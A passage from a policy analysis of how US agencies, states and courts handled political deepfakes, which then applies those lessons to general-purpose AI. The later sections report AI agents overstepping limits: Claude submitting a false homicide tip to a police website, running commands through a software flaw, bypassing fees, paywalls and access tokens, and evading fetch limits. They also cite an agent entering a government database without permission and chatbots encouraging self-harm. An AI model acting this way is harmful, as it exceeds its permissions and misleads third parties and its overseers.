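No agency or prosecutor appears to have acted. Talarico responded with his own video, in which he noted that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," he said.

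### Van Orden's videos of Rebecca Cooke

Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted several AI videos of his Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke, on X. In one from August 4, the fake Cooke says she is running for Congress to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and to give every illegal immigrant free healthcare. In another she says, "Let the peasants eat cake." Van Orden made the videos with Grok, X's built-in AI tool, and X automatically labeled them "Grok Imagine", as Lehr (2026) reported in *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*.

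The federal agencies had the same problems as with Paxton's ad, because there was no phone call, station or sale involved and the candidate posted the ad under his own name. Wisconsin law looked more promising. The state passed a law on AI in political ads in 2024, and unlike Texas's, it isn't limited to the last 30 days before an election. A political ad with AI-made video and sound must carry the words "This content generated by AI" for as long as that material is on screen. Each violation can cost up to $1,000, according to Stafford Rosenbaum's *Wisconsin’s New Regulation of AI and Deepfakes in Political Communications*.

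But the law covers advertisements, and an unpaid post on X did not count as one. State Representative Jodi Emerson, a co-sponsor, agreed that the law did not apply to Van Orden's posts, though she called them "repulsive" in Up North News' *Van Orden’s deepfake videos don’t violate state law*. If he had paid to run the clip as an ad, it would probably have needed the label.

Wisconsin also forbids knowingly false statements meant to affect how people vote. Public Citizen and Common Cause have asked the Wisconsin Elections Commission to clarify when a deepfake breaks that law. A case under the law would face the constitutional protection for false political speech that defeated California's ban.

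Cooke's lawyers turned to defamation law in a cease-and-desist letter on September 30, writing that Wisconsin's common law "fills the gaps yet remaining" in its statutes on AI fakes. Van Orden knew the words were false, since he had made them with Grok, but Cooke would have struggled to show that anyone believed them. A real candidate would not announce a plan to profit from corruption, and the "Grok Imagine" label would have helped Van Orden argue that viewers understood the joke.

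Van Orden replied with another Grok video, of a duck shouting "Cease and desist!"

Van Orden's critics had a stronger case after one of his campaign accounts posted an ad before an October 20 debate. According to Cooke's campaign, the ad contained an AI-generated image of her. Cassandra Butzler, an Eau Claire resident, filed a complaint with the Wisconsin Ethics Commission (Focal News, *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image*, 2026). Van Orden's spokesperson called the complaint a "cheap publicity stunt".

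This time the complaint did involve an advertisement, but the advertisement may not have contained "synthetic media", which the law defines as audio or video, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Focal News and *Ethics Complaint Filed Over Rep. Van Orden’s Use of AI* (Redman, 2026) both described a fake image. If it was a still picture, the commission faces the same difficulty as Texas did over the mailer with fake images of Dade Phelan. The commission does not appear to have ruled, and a $1,000 penalty after the election would matter little in a close congressional race.

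### What candidates, platforms and broadcasters did instead

A cease-and-desist letter warns of a possible lawsuit but has no legal force of its own. Cooke's letter did not stop Van Orden, whose debate ad came out about three weeks later. Goodwin's criminal complaint may have been more effective, since Patrick's campaign removed its ads afterward.

Platforms' rules covered more than federal law. In November 2023, Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic AI depictions of people and events, and Meta followed with a similar rule in January 2024. These rules apply to paid ads and depend largely on advertisers' honesty, a weakness they share with the FCC's proposal for broadcasters.

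X automatically labeled the Cooke videos "Grok Imagine" because its own tool had made them, so the label did not depend on the poster's honesty. But the name means something only to people who know the product, and a video made with another company's software might have had no label. Sridhar warns advertisers that a platform's label may not satisfy a state's rules on wording and duration, and X's label would not have met Wisconsin's.

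Sridhar favors industry self-regulation as a supplement to the law. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, has principles for political ads and a purple icon that links viewers to information about the sponsor. The nonprofit BBB National Programs runs a program that monitors compliance and can refer cases to government agencies. For deepfakes, a referral would often return the case to agencies that lack the power to deal with it.

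TV stations could have refused deepfakes from outside groups, but there is little public sign that they turned any away. They had a financial reason not to, since outside groups buy so many ads. In the Texas Senate race, for example, these groups accounted for 82.5% of the more than $112 million spent on ads between September 8 and 27.

Fact-checkers could at least identify what was fake. When the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image in June of what looked like a female version of Talarico, PolitiFact reported that Google's Gemini had identified most or all of it as made with Google's AI. That is stronger evidence than a journalist noticing odd-looking hands, but the method works only if the company whose AI made the image can detect its own output.

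### Whether the ads moved votes

No study appears to have measured how many votes the 2026 ads changed. The election results are very weak evidence of whether the ads changed votes, because many other things affected the results.

Strategists and experts told Reuters in the spring that the ads seemed to be effective. The same story, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), cited a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to spot deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. Videos that affect opinions in a study may not change votes, particularly in a race where most people already support a party.

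Some campaign operatives disagreed, telling Axios in April that most voters could tell what was real and that a campaign caught trying to mislead them risked looking dishonest. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* likewise argues from polling and other research that AI ads may backfire because Americans distrust AI.

An ad may still influence viewers who know it is fake, though both sides assume otherwise. According to Walker, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work anyway, and Ridout agrees. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it, even among people who believed the warning. However, the participants were judging a stranger, while voters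 usually already know something about a candidate.

When he struck down California's ban, Judge Mendez largely took the view that labels and counter-speech are enough. That view is weaker if labels don't fully work, but this doesn't make the case for a ban much stronger, because a voter who knows that Cooke never said those words and thinks less of her anyway has not been deceived. Political cartoons have always influenced opinion in this way, and the First Amendment protects them.

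Counter-speech also burdens the targeted candidate. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time correcting fakes and less explaining their own plans. He also worries that some voters will respond by doubting everything, including the true things a candidate says.

Talarico and Cooke were relatively well placed to respond. Their opponents posted the fakes publicly, under their own names, more than 50 days before the election, and reporters quickly described them as fake. Kathy Sullivan had less than two days to respond to Kramer's robocall, and the voters who most needed her correction had received the call privately, with no reporter listening.

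## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 2023 and 2026, officials, courts and candidates responded to deepfakes of politicians in many ways, but few of the responses made anyone pay or stop. In each case, one fact, such as a phone call, a request for money or a paid ad, largely determined who could act.

| Case | Fact that triggered the law | Who could act | Who did | Time taken | What someone paid or stopped |
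|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden robocall | A recorded call without consent, from a false number, about voting | FCC, state prosecutors, people who got the call | All of them | 16 days to the FCC's first order; 22 months to the voters' judgment | Lingo settled for $1 million; a court banned Kramer from repeating the calls; Kramer refuses to pay |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | An artificial voice on a call without consent | FCC, states, people who get such calls | FCC | 18 days after the Biden calls | No known payment depends on the ruling |
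| FEC deepfake petition | A candidate posing as an opponent, or anyone posing as a candidate to raise money | FEC, with four votes | FEC, by restating the ban | 14 months | Nothing |
| FCC label proposal | A political ad on radio or TV | FCC, if the Communications Act allowed it | FCC, which never adopted a final rule | Open since July 2024 | Nothing |
| FTC impersonation rule | Posing as a government body or business in commerce | FTC | FTC, though not for individuals | 27 months from first notice to rule in effect | No known case over a faked politician |
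| State deepfake laws | A deceptive or unlabeled fake, often close to an election | Prosecutors, election officials, candidates | About 31 legislatures | Seven years since Texas's law | No known penalty; Dan Patrick's campaign removed two ads |
| 2026 attack ads | Usually none | FEC in theory, a few state officials, the candidate shown | Mostly the candidates shown | No ruling before the election | Nothing |

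The only large payment over a faked politician came from Lingo, a phone company that neither wrote nor recorded the fake. The laws that produced results mostly depended on facts an investigator can check without judging a political message, such as whether the recipient consented, whose number appeared, and whether the caller gave a name. Laws that depend on whether a fake deceives voters or harms a candidate have produced no known penalty.

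### Three kinds of failure

Some responses failed because the law did not cover the conduct. No statute clearly made Eleven Labs responsible for the fake Biden voice. The FCC's ruling on AI voices covers phone calls but not online posts. FECA's ban on posing as an opponent does not cover super PACs or consultants who work alone, and the FTC's impersonation rule probably does not cover a challenger who has never held office. Texas's ban covers only video, so it did not apply to the mailer with fake images of Dade Phelan. Wisconsin's label law did not apply to Derrick Van Orden's unpaid posts about Rebecca Cooke.

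In other cases, a body with power did not use it. The FTC proposed in 2024 to protect individuals from impersonation but has not adopted the proposal. The FCC's Democratic majority had about six months to adopt its label rule but did not, although a court might have found that it lacked the power to do so. The Justice Department has had Kramer's unpaid fine since December 2024 but has not sued to collect it. It can still sue until September 2029, so this failure may be only a delay.

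Courts blocked the remaining rules. California, Hawaii and Montana had laws that covered the relevant fakes, but federal judges ruled against all three on free speech grounds. A court also ruled against California's separate law on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230. These are not gaps in jurisdiction, because a ban like California's would still be unconstitutional if a different office had the same power. Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle, but not the First Amendment one.

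Kramer's acquittal fits none of these descriptions. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him under existing law but did not persuade the jury, which can happen in any criminal case.

It can be hard to tell whether an agency lacks a power or has left it unused, especially when its own members disagree, as the FEC's did in 2024. Public Citizen reads FECA to mean that a candidate who invents an opponent's words is speaking for that opponent, in which case the FEC declined to use a power it had. The Institute for Free Speech argues that the FEC had no such power. No court has decided the question, so it is unclear whether the FEC lacks power over Ken Paxton's fabricated monologue for James Talarico or has left that power unused.

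### Many responses to one call, almost none to the ads

Kramer's 9,581 calls led to two proposed FCC fines, an order that threatened to cut Lingo off from other networks, a criminal trial, a federal lawsuit, a Justice Department filing in that lawsuit and two new state laws. In 2026, campaigns and their allies spent more than $137 million on ads made at least partly with AI. Many of those ads deceived nobody, but officials, by contrast with the Kramer case, did almost nothing even about the ones that attributed invented words to an opponent.

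Comparing Kramer and Paxton directly doesn't help much, because their cases differ in too many ways. Kramer used the phone, hid his identity and lied about voting. He says he made the calls on his own, although a rival campaign had hired him for other work. Paxton posted his ad on X under his own name, lied about an opponent and was himself the candidate. Kramer also acted in 2024, before the FEC lost its quorum and the president removed two FTC commissioners.

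Other cases help show which of these differences mattered. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign circulated AI-altered images of Donald Trump online. No federal agency appears to have acted, even though the FEC had a quorum and a Democrat was president, so the change of administration cannot be the main reason agencies did not act in 2026. The FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman $5.1 million even though they used no AI, named their own organization and called from Burkman's real number, so neither a cloned voice nor a disguised caller was necessary for a fine.

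The most important difference between the cases was whether the deepfake was delivered by phone. If Paxton had played the fake Talarico monologue in calls to 10,000 mobile phones without the recipients' consent, the FCC, state attorneys general and every recipient could have acted without having to decide whether it was satire.

The type of lie also mattered. Kramer, like Wohl and Burkman, tried to keep people from voting, which made older election and civil rights laws relevant. Four-fifths of the three New Hampshire voters' damages came from state election law. No comparable laws protect a candidate from invented quotations, apart from defamation law, which is slow and has demanding requirements.

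### How the phone came to have so many regulators

Law professor Jacob Gersen named these two situations in the title of a 2006 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction. Jurisdictions overlap when several bodies have power over the same conduct, and underlap when no body clearly does. An illegal robocall is a case of overlap, while a super PAC's deepfake on social media is close to pure underlap at the federal level.

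Congress rarely plans such a pattern in full. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012) say lawmakers divide power because committees want a share for the agencies they oversee, members want to take credit and shift blame, and opponents compromise by splitting it. They also say that a division may be an accident of laws passed years apart, and that nobody might vote for the resulting system as a whole.

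Historical accident best explains the deepfake cases. Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914, the Communications Act in 1934, FECA's ban on posing as an opponent in 1976, and the TCPA in 1991. The TCPA is useful against cloned voices because people in 1991 hated automated calls. Media like X did not exist yet, so nobody had a similar reason to regulate them.

Freeman and Rossi distinguish agencies that share the same function from agencies that have related jobs in different sectors. The FCC and the states share a function because both can enforce the robocall law. The rest of the field is divided by sector, with the FEC overseeing candidates, the FTC overseeing commerce and no agency responsible for the whole. Freeman and Rossi give the example of food safety, in which 15 federal agencies have a part. Their account of financial regulation before the 2010 reforms is an even closer match, because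 several agencies could supervise one bank while some nonbank firms escaped regulation.

They argue that agencies in this position do better when they coordinate, since each can contribute its expertise without working against the others. The New Hampshire case supports this argument. Phone companies traced the calls, the FCC obtained records and a recorded interview, and a federal magistrate judge later relied on the FCC's findings when she tripled the voters' damages. In 2024, the FCC and the FEC worked against each other. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's chair, told the FCC to stay out of campaign ads, and by the end of the year neither agency had a deepfake rule.

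But coordination would have achieved less in the second case than in the first. An FCC label would have applied to a TV ad regardless of the FEC's view, but no agreement between the agencies could have given the FCC power over X. Public Citizen's proposed rule would have covered Paxton's ad, and the FEC could have adopted it without the FCC's help. Coordination helps agencies make better use of the powers they already have, so it remedies overlap better than underlap.

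A different theory predicts that Congress will create too many programs. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Michael Doran attributes duplication to congressional committees, whose jurisdictions overlap and whose members gain from every program they add. He cites more than a hundred federal programs for surface transportation and 82 to improve teacher quality. On this theory, several committees would have been eager to claim jurisdiction over deepfakes.

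Congress has acted on intimate images but has passed nothing on deepfakes of politicians. One reason may be that a transportation program gives a committee something to offer constituents, while a rule on campaign ads offers them little. Members of Congress are also candidates, so such a rule would both restrict and protect them.

### Why regulators hold back

William Buzbee, a law professor, argues that regulators neglect some problems because many of them could act and none has to. He calls such a problem a regulatory commons, by analogy with a shared pasture that nobody looks after. Each regulator has little to gain by acting, because the public is unlikely to blame any one of them for the present situation, they cannot control each other, and one regulator's efforts may fail because of what another does.

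In the New Hampshire case, the FCC was plainly the federal agency for phone calls, and people would have blamed it for doing nothing. It therefore did not face a commons, so the case does not refute Buzbee, even though a fake that fell under many authorities got the most attention.

The broadcast proposal fits Buzbee's argument better. Brendan Carr objected that viewers would see a label on TV and none on YouTube, which is an example of one regulator's work losing value because others do not act. But the proposal also counts against the argument, since the FCC volunteered to act when few people would have blamed it for doing nothing.

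Buzbee's theory doesn't predict the state laws on election deepfakes very well. About 31 states passed such laws, although each could have waited for Congress or for the other states. Legislators get the credit when a bill passes, while the prosecutor who has to use the law faces a weak case, an argument about satire and a constitutional challenge. The theory does help to explain why officials have made so little use of these laws.

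Agencies may also avoid a subject for their own reasons. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, points out that agencies sometimes deny having power, though many people assume they always want more. The Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for years. Gersen suggests that an agency may prefer to guard its existing territory or to avoid especially controversial subjects.

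In 2024, the FEC's chair defended the agency's exclusive control over campaign disclaimers but denied that it could prohibit deliberately false AI content. Together, these positions would have left no federal agency able to write a rule against such content.

Outside complaints are supposed to correct this sort of inaction. Gersen describes a theory in which Congress relies on interest groups to raise the alarm instead of watching agencies constantly. Public Citizen did so in 2023. The alarm seems to have worked, since a Senate committee approved several bills, but Congress enacted none of them.

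### Overlap as insurance

Martin Landau, a political scientist, began a 1969 defense of overlap in government with the story of a flight with a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely because other parts of the plane could compensate. Landau argued that redundancy makes airliners reliable and could do the same for public agencies. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post that explains Landau through early work on transistors, notes that redundancy usually costs far less than making every part perfect.

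The benefit of having several bodies able to act against a fake can be large. If three bodies could act, each fails half the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in eight.

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

New Hampshire comes close to this model. The FCC's fine went uncollected because the commission cannot collect it alone, and the prosecution failed because the jury was not convinced. The voters' lawsuit did not depend on either and produced a judgment and a nationwide injunction. With only one enforcer, there would have been a good chance of no result.

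Landau's theory also explains the 2026 ads, because there were almost no backup enforcers for Paxton's ad. The FEC was the only federal agency with a plausible claim to authority, and it lacked the quorum it needed to open an investigation. This is only modest support for the theory, since almost anyone would expect fewer enforcers to do less.

His more distinctive argument is that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Several parties can enforce the TCPA, including private plaintiffs, whose lawsuits regularly test the FCC's reading of it. Since 2025, trial judges no longer have to accept that reading. FECA gives the FEC exclusive control of civil enforcement, apart from a slow exception for complainants whose cases it ignores,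 so few people could prove the FEC wrong if it misinterpreted what it means to speak for an opponent.

Law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell's *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006) examined how Congress should divide work among intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Freeman and Rossi cite it for the idea that dividing power makes it harder for an interest group to capture a regulator, because the group has to win over several. But dividing authority over deepfakes among three federal agencies gave little protection against a president who could change the leadership of all three. In early 2025, the president removed members of both the FEC and the FTC and chose a new chair for the FCC.

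State attorneys general, state courts and private plaintiffs do not answer to the president, so they are a more independent backup than additional federal agencies. Whether state laws remain in force therefore matters more than how many federal agencies are involved. That independence also helps explain why the private right to sue over robocalls has been so useful.

Overlap also has drawbacks. Freeman and Rossi include among them inconsistent duties for the people an agency regulates, and the state deepfake laws impose such duties. A campaign that buys ads in several states has to check different wording, time limits and exemptions. This burden falls mainly on campaigns that try to comply, not on people like Kramer who don't. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, sees balancing combined and divided decisions as a permanent problem.

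### Party, free speech and the president

Partisan deadlock is the most familiar explanation for federal inaction, and some votes support it. In 2023 the FEC split 3–3 on whether even to seek comments on Public Citizen's first petition, and the FCC proposed its broadcast labels by a 3–2 party-line vote. Republicans have also had more to lose from new rules since 2026, when their side made at least four-fifths of the AI ads.

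Partisan deadlock mattered most at the FEC, where the law gives each party a veto, though two commissioners from each party drafted the agency's interpretive rule. The FCC's ruling on AI voices was unanimous, and both parties have usually supported the state laws. Democrats held majorities at the FCC and the FTC through 2024, but the FCC did not finish its proposal on broadcast labels and the FTC did not finish its proposal on impersonating individuals.

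Free speech doctrine explains more, because it is the direct reason some state laws failed in court and it probably made officials cautious elsewhere. It also explains why the robocall law does so well. A judge can decide whether someone consented to a call without weighing its political message, whereas a ban on deceptive fakes of candidates punishes the message itself.

The doctrine does not, however, prevent the Justice Department from suing Kramer or the FEC from pursuing a scammer who collects donations in a cloned voice. It may also allow the narrower ban on lies about voting procedures that Judge John Mendez suggested to California.

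Presidential control explains the least about how the gaps began and more about why they persist. Before the 2025 dismissals, the FEC had declined to write its rule, and the FCC and the FTC had left their proposals unfinished. The Supreme Court did not rule on FTC commissioners until June 2026. The failure to collect fines also predates the dismissals, since the Justice Department had not collected the fine in one robocall case from 2018.

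The president's influence is clearer in the FEC's long shutdown, which began after he removed one commissioner and others left. But the FTC started enforcing the Take It Down Act in May 2026 under the same president, with only Republican commissioners. An agency under close White House control can still act when Congress gives it a specific job that the White House supports.

### Whether the missing rule is a protection

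Some people think the absence of a federal rule on political deepfakes is good because it protects speakers from the government. Carr in 2024, the Institute for Free Speech and several Republican FEC members argued, in different ways, that agencies should not police the truth of campaign messages without clear instructions from Congress.

The argument is strong for an ad like Paxton's. Viewers knew who had posted it, Talarico answered during the campaign, and a regulator would have had to decide whether a crayon and an invented speech about God were satire. Presidents now have more control over the agencies that would make such decisions. Given Carr's warnings to broadcasters over polls, a candidate from the other party might not want the FCC to judge campaign ads.

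It is less clear that Congress chose this protection. Freeman and Rossi describe a case in which Congress deliberately separated powers, having one body set workplace safety standards and another hear disputes about them. The FEC's need for votes from both parties is also deliberate, as is the ban on stations censoring candidates. But nothing suggests that Congress considered fake recordings in 1976 and decided to leave independent consultants free to make them.

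The First Amendment argument is weakest when a deepfake imitates a candidate to take people's money or tell them not to vote. Kramer's listeners did not know who was speaking, and they had less than two days to learn the truth. A scammer who uses a candidate's cloned voice to raise money is not contributing to a debate that the First Amendment needs to protect.

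## What the pattern predicts for general-purpose AI

Which laws applied to deepfakes depended on how someone used the technology, and most of the software involved did a single job. But companies can build one general-purpose model into a homework helper, a medical service and an agent that fills in web forms. The same model could encourage a teenager to self-harm, mistakenly renew a patient's blood pressure medicine and send a false tip to the police. A state attorney general might handle the first incident, a medical board or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the second, and a local prosecutor the third.

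One product can raise nearly as many issues. Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters that they or other users have designed. In October 2026 its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Two days later a coalition of state attorneys general sent the court a list of problems to settle before any sale: child safety, age checks, chatbots posing as doctors and the privacy of users' conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI lawsuits.

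A fault in the model itself is harder to assign to an agency. If training makes a model too willing to work around obstacles, the fault can show up in every product built on it. A medical board that finds the problem in a prescribing app can stop the app, but it cannot make the model's developer retrain the model.

### Five predictions and what would disprove them

The deepfake cases suggest how US authorities will respond to general-purpose AI:

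- **The agency whose law covers the channel acts first.** The FCC did so with the fake Biden robocall because Kramer had used the phone. The prediction fails if a body with general powers acts before any specialist agency.
- **Penalties depend on a side feature of the conduct.** The FCC fined Kramer over a false phone number, although people were angry about the cloned voice and the lie about voting. The prediction fails if a company pays a penalty for the main harm, such as a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager.
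- **The maker of the tool escapes while authorities pursue the user.** Kramer faced several cases and Eleven Labs faced none. The prediction fails if authorities mainly pursue developers.
- **Consumer protection law becomes the default.** The FTC could do little about political deepfakes because few of them involved commerce. AI companies sell subscriptions, which removes most of that difficulty. The prediction fails if authorities mostly rely on other laws.
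- **States act before Congress.** They did so with election deepfakes. The prediction fails if Congress regulates a harm first.

Four cases from 2026 provide a limited test of the pattern. All had begun by December 2026, so they can show whether the pattern fits other harms but not whether anyone could have foreseen them. All four made the news, and authorities may handle obscure cases differently.

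### Companion chatbots and the sale of Character.AI's chats

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, critics alleged that its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors and encouraged talk of self-harm, and in 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Several families sued, and the company agreed to settle their cases in January 2026.

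States did more than the federal government about companion chatbots. New York and California passed laws on them in 2025, and Kentucky sued Character.AI. The FTC demanded information from companies that run these chatbots, but it does not appear to have sued Character.AI, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law on them.

States have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people use as a companion. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, including by giving information to school shooters. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

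Character Technologies' bankruptcy gave the states an unusual way to intervene. The company planned to auction its platform on December 1, along with data from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data included chat histories linked to user profiles and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only disclosed bidder was a firm created one day before its selection.

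Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court in late November to reject the sale. They pointed out that the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell their personal information. Under bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to transfer customers' data can sell the data only in a way that fits the promise, or after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale and a judge has approved it at a hearing. To approve it, the judge must find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

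What the chatbots had said to children made the sale alarming, but the states' best legal argument was a sentence in a privacy policy.

The states appear to have got part of what they wanted. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Users' data will move with the platform, but the company said that under-18s' accounts and data will not. It did not credit the states for this exclusion, and a cautious buyer might have insisted on it anyway. The sale still includes adults' chats, even though the company made its promise to them too.

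### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

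The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them on October 7, a date that comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four types of misbehavior:

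- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It considered the impact minimal.

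It is not obvious which law the tip broke. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense when you know you have none. Claude's submission fits that description closely, but the law punishes people and companies, and no one at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when Claude sent it. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intentional access. Prosecutors could prove Kramer's intent from his emails and admissions, but an AI agent may leave a complete record of actions that no person intended.

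A company that keeps running agents on the open internet after learning that they submit false forms will find it harder to claim that the next false form was an accident.

The FTC responded with consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) had first reported the subpoenas in Axios, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi's source also expected the agency to make top executives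 testify.

The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC could build a case. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers, and a tip in a spam folder caused them little injury. But if a company told customers that it kept its agents contained when it did not, the FTC could call that statement deceptive. Much of the agency's early data security work similarly held companies to promises in their privacy policies. A penalty would then depend on what the company had said about its safeguards, so a company that made no promises might face less risk from the FTC.

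### AI that prescribes medicine in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. On January 6, 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider had already written. The office signed the 12-month agreement with Doctronic and the state's professional licensing division (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Such agreements can include compensation for users, time to fix violations and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

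In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The board strongly recommended suspending the program, which covers medicines for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter. The AI office and the licensing division replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The program was still running in October.

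That month Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) lists a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from a list of approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other topical products, and it does not treat severe acne.

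Doctors' oversight loosens in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be more useful if the company had said how serious the disagreements were.

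A state can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had to review it before the pilot began. She also asked whether an AI can lawfully prescribe. Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". States decide whom to license, so Utah could argue that its agreement is enough, but the legislators who wrote that phrase presumably meant human practitioners.

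A House bill from January 2025 would have let AI count as a practitioner if it had state authorization and FDA clearance. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. The FDA does not appear to have publicly objected to either program.

Other states are following Utah. Arizona and Texas have created sandboxes for AI, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. States are acting before Congress, as they did with deepfakes, but this time to permit a technology rather than restrict it.

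### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a state court in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an order barring further development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. One of them, Public Citizen, had petitioned the FEC over deepfakes.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue a business that has broken almost any other law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, though California's highest court has held that a nonprofit can qualify by diverting its resources to fight the practice. Private plaintiffs can ask for an order to stop the practice and for the return of money the business took from them, but they cannot collect damages.

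The plaintiffs object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

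They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the public's health or comfort. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes chief executives on the danger of AI and lists incidents that include the Philadelphia tip. In two others, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database without permission, and Claude got around a paywall to reach Georgia vote data.

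No court had ruled on these claims when the plaintiffs filed, and an order stopping all frontier development would be extraordinary. The judge would have to define a frontier model and restrain companies whose foreign competitors could continue. The claim about hacking is the strongest because the incidents have happened and computer crime laws already address that conduct. If the plaintiffs win anything, it will more likely be limits on how companies test and deploy agents than a ban on building more capable models. A court order against self-improving AI would prove this forecast wrong.

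States have also asked judges for such limits. Florida asked the court in its ChatGPT case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal reported that, after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The request may have influenced OpenAI before any judge ruled on it, although the company also had its own safety reasons for pausing.

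Another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A company could therefore face one suit for developing AI too fast and another for agreeing with its rivals to go slower. A company that slows down on its own avoids the antitrust problem but risks falling behind.

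### Which predictions hold

| Prediction | Companion chatbots | Claude's false tip | Prescribing in Utah | Lawsuit against frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency for the channel acts first | Fails | Fails | Partly holds | Fails |
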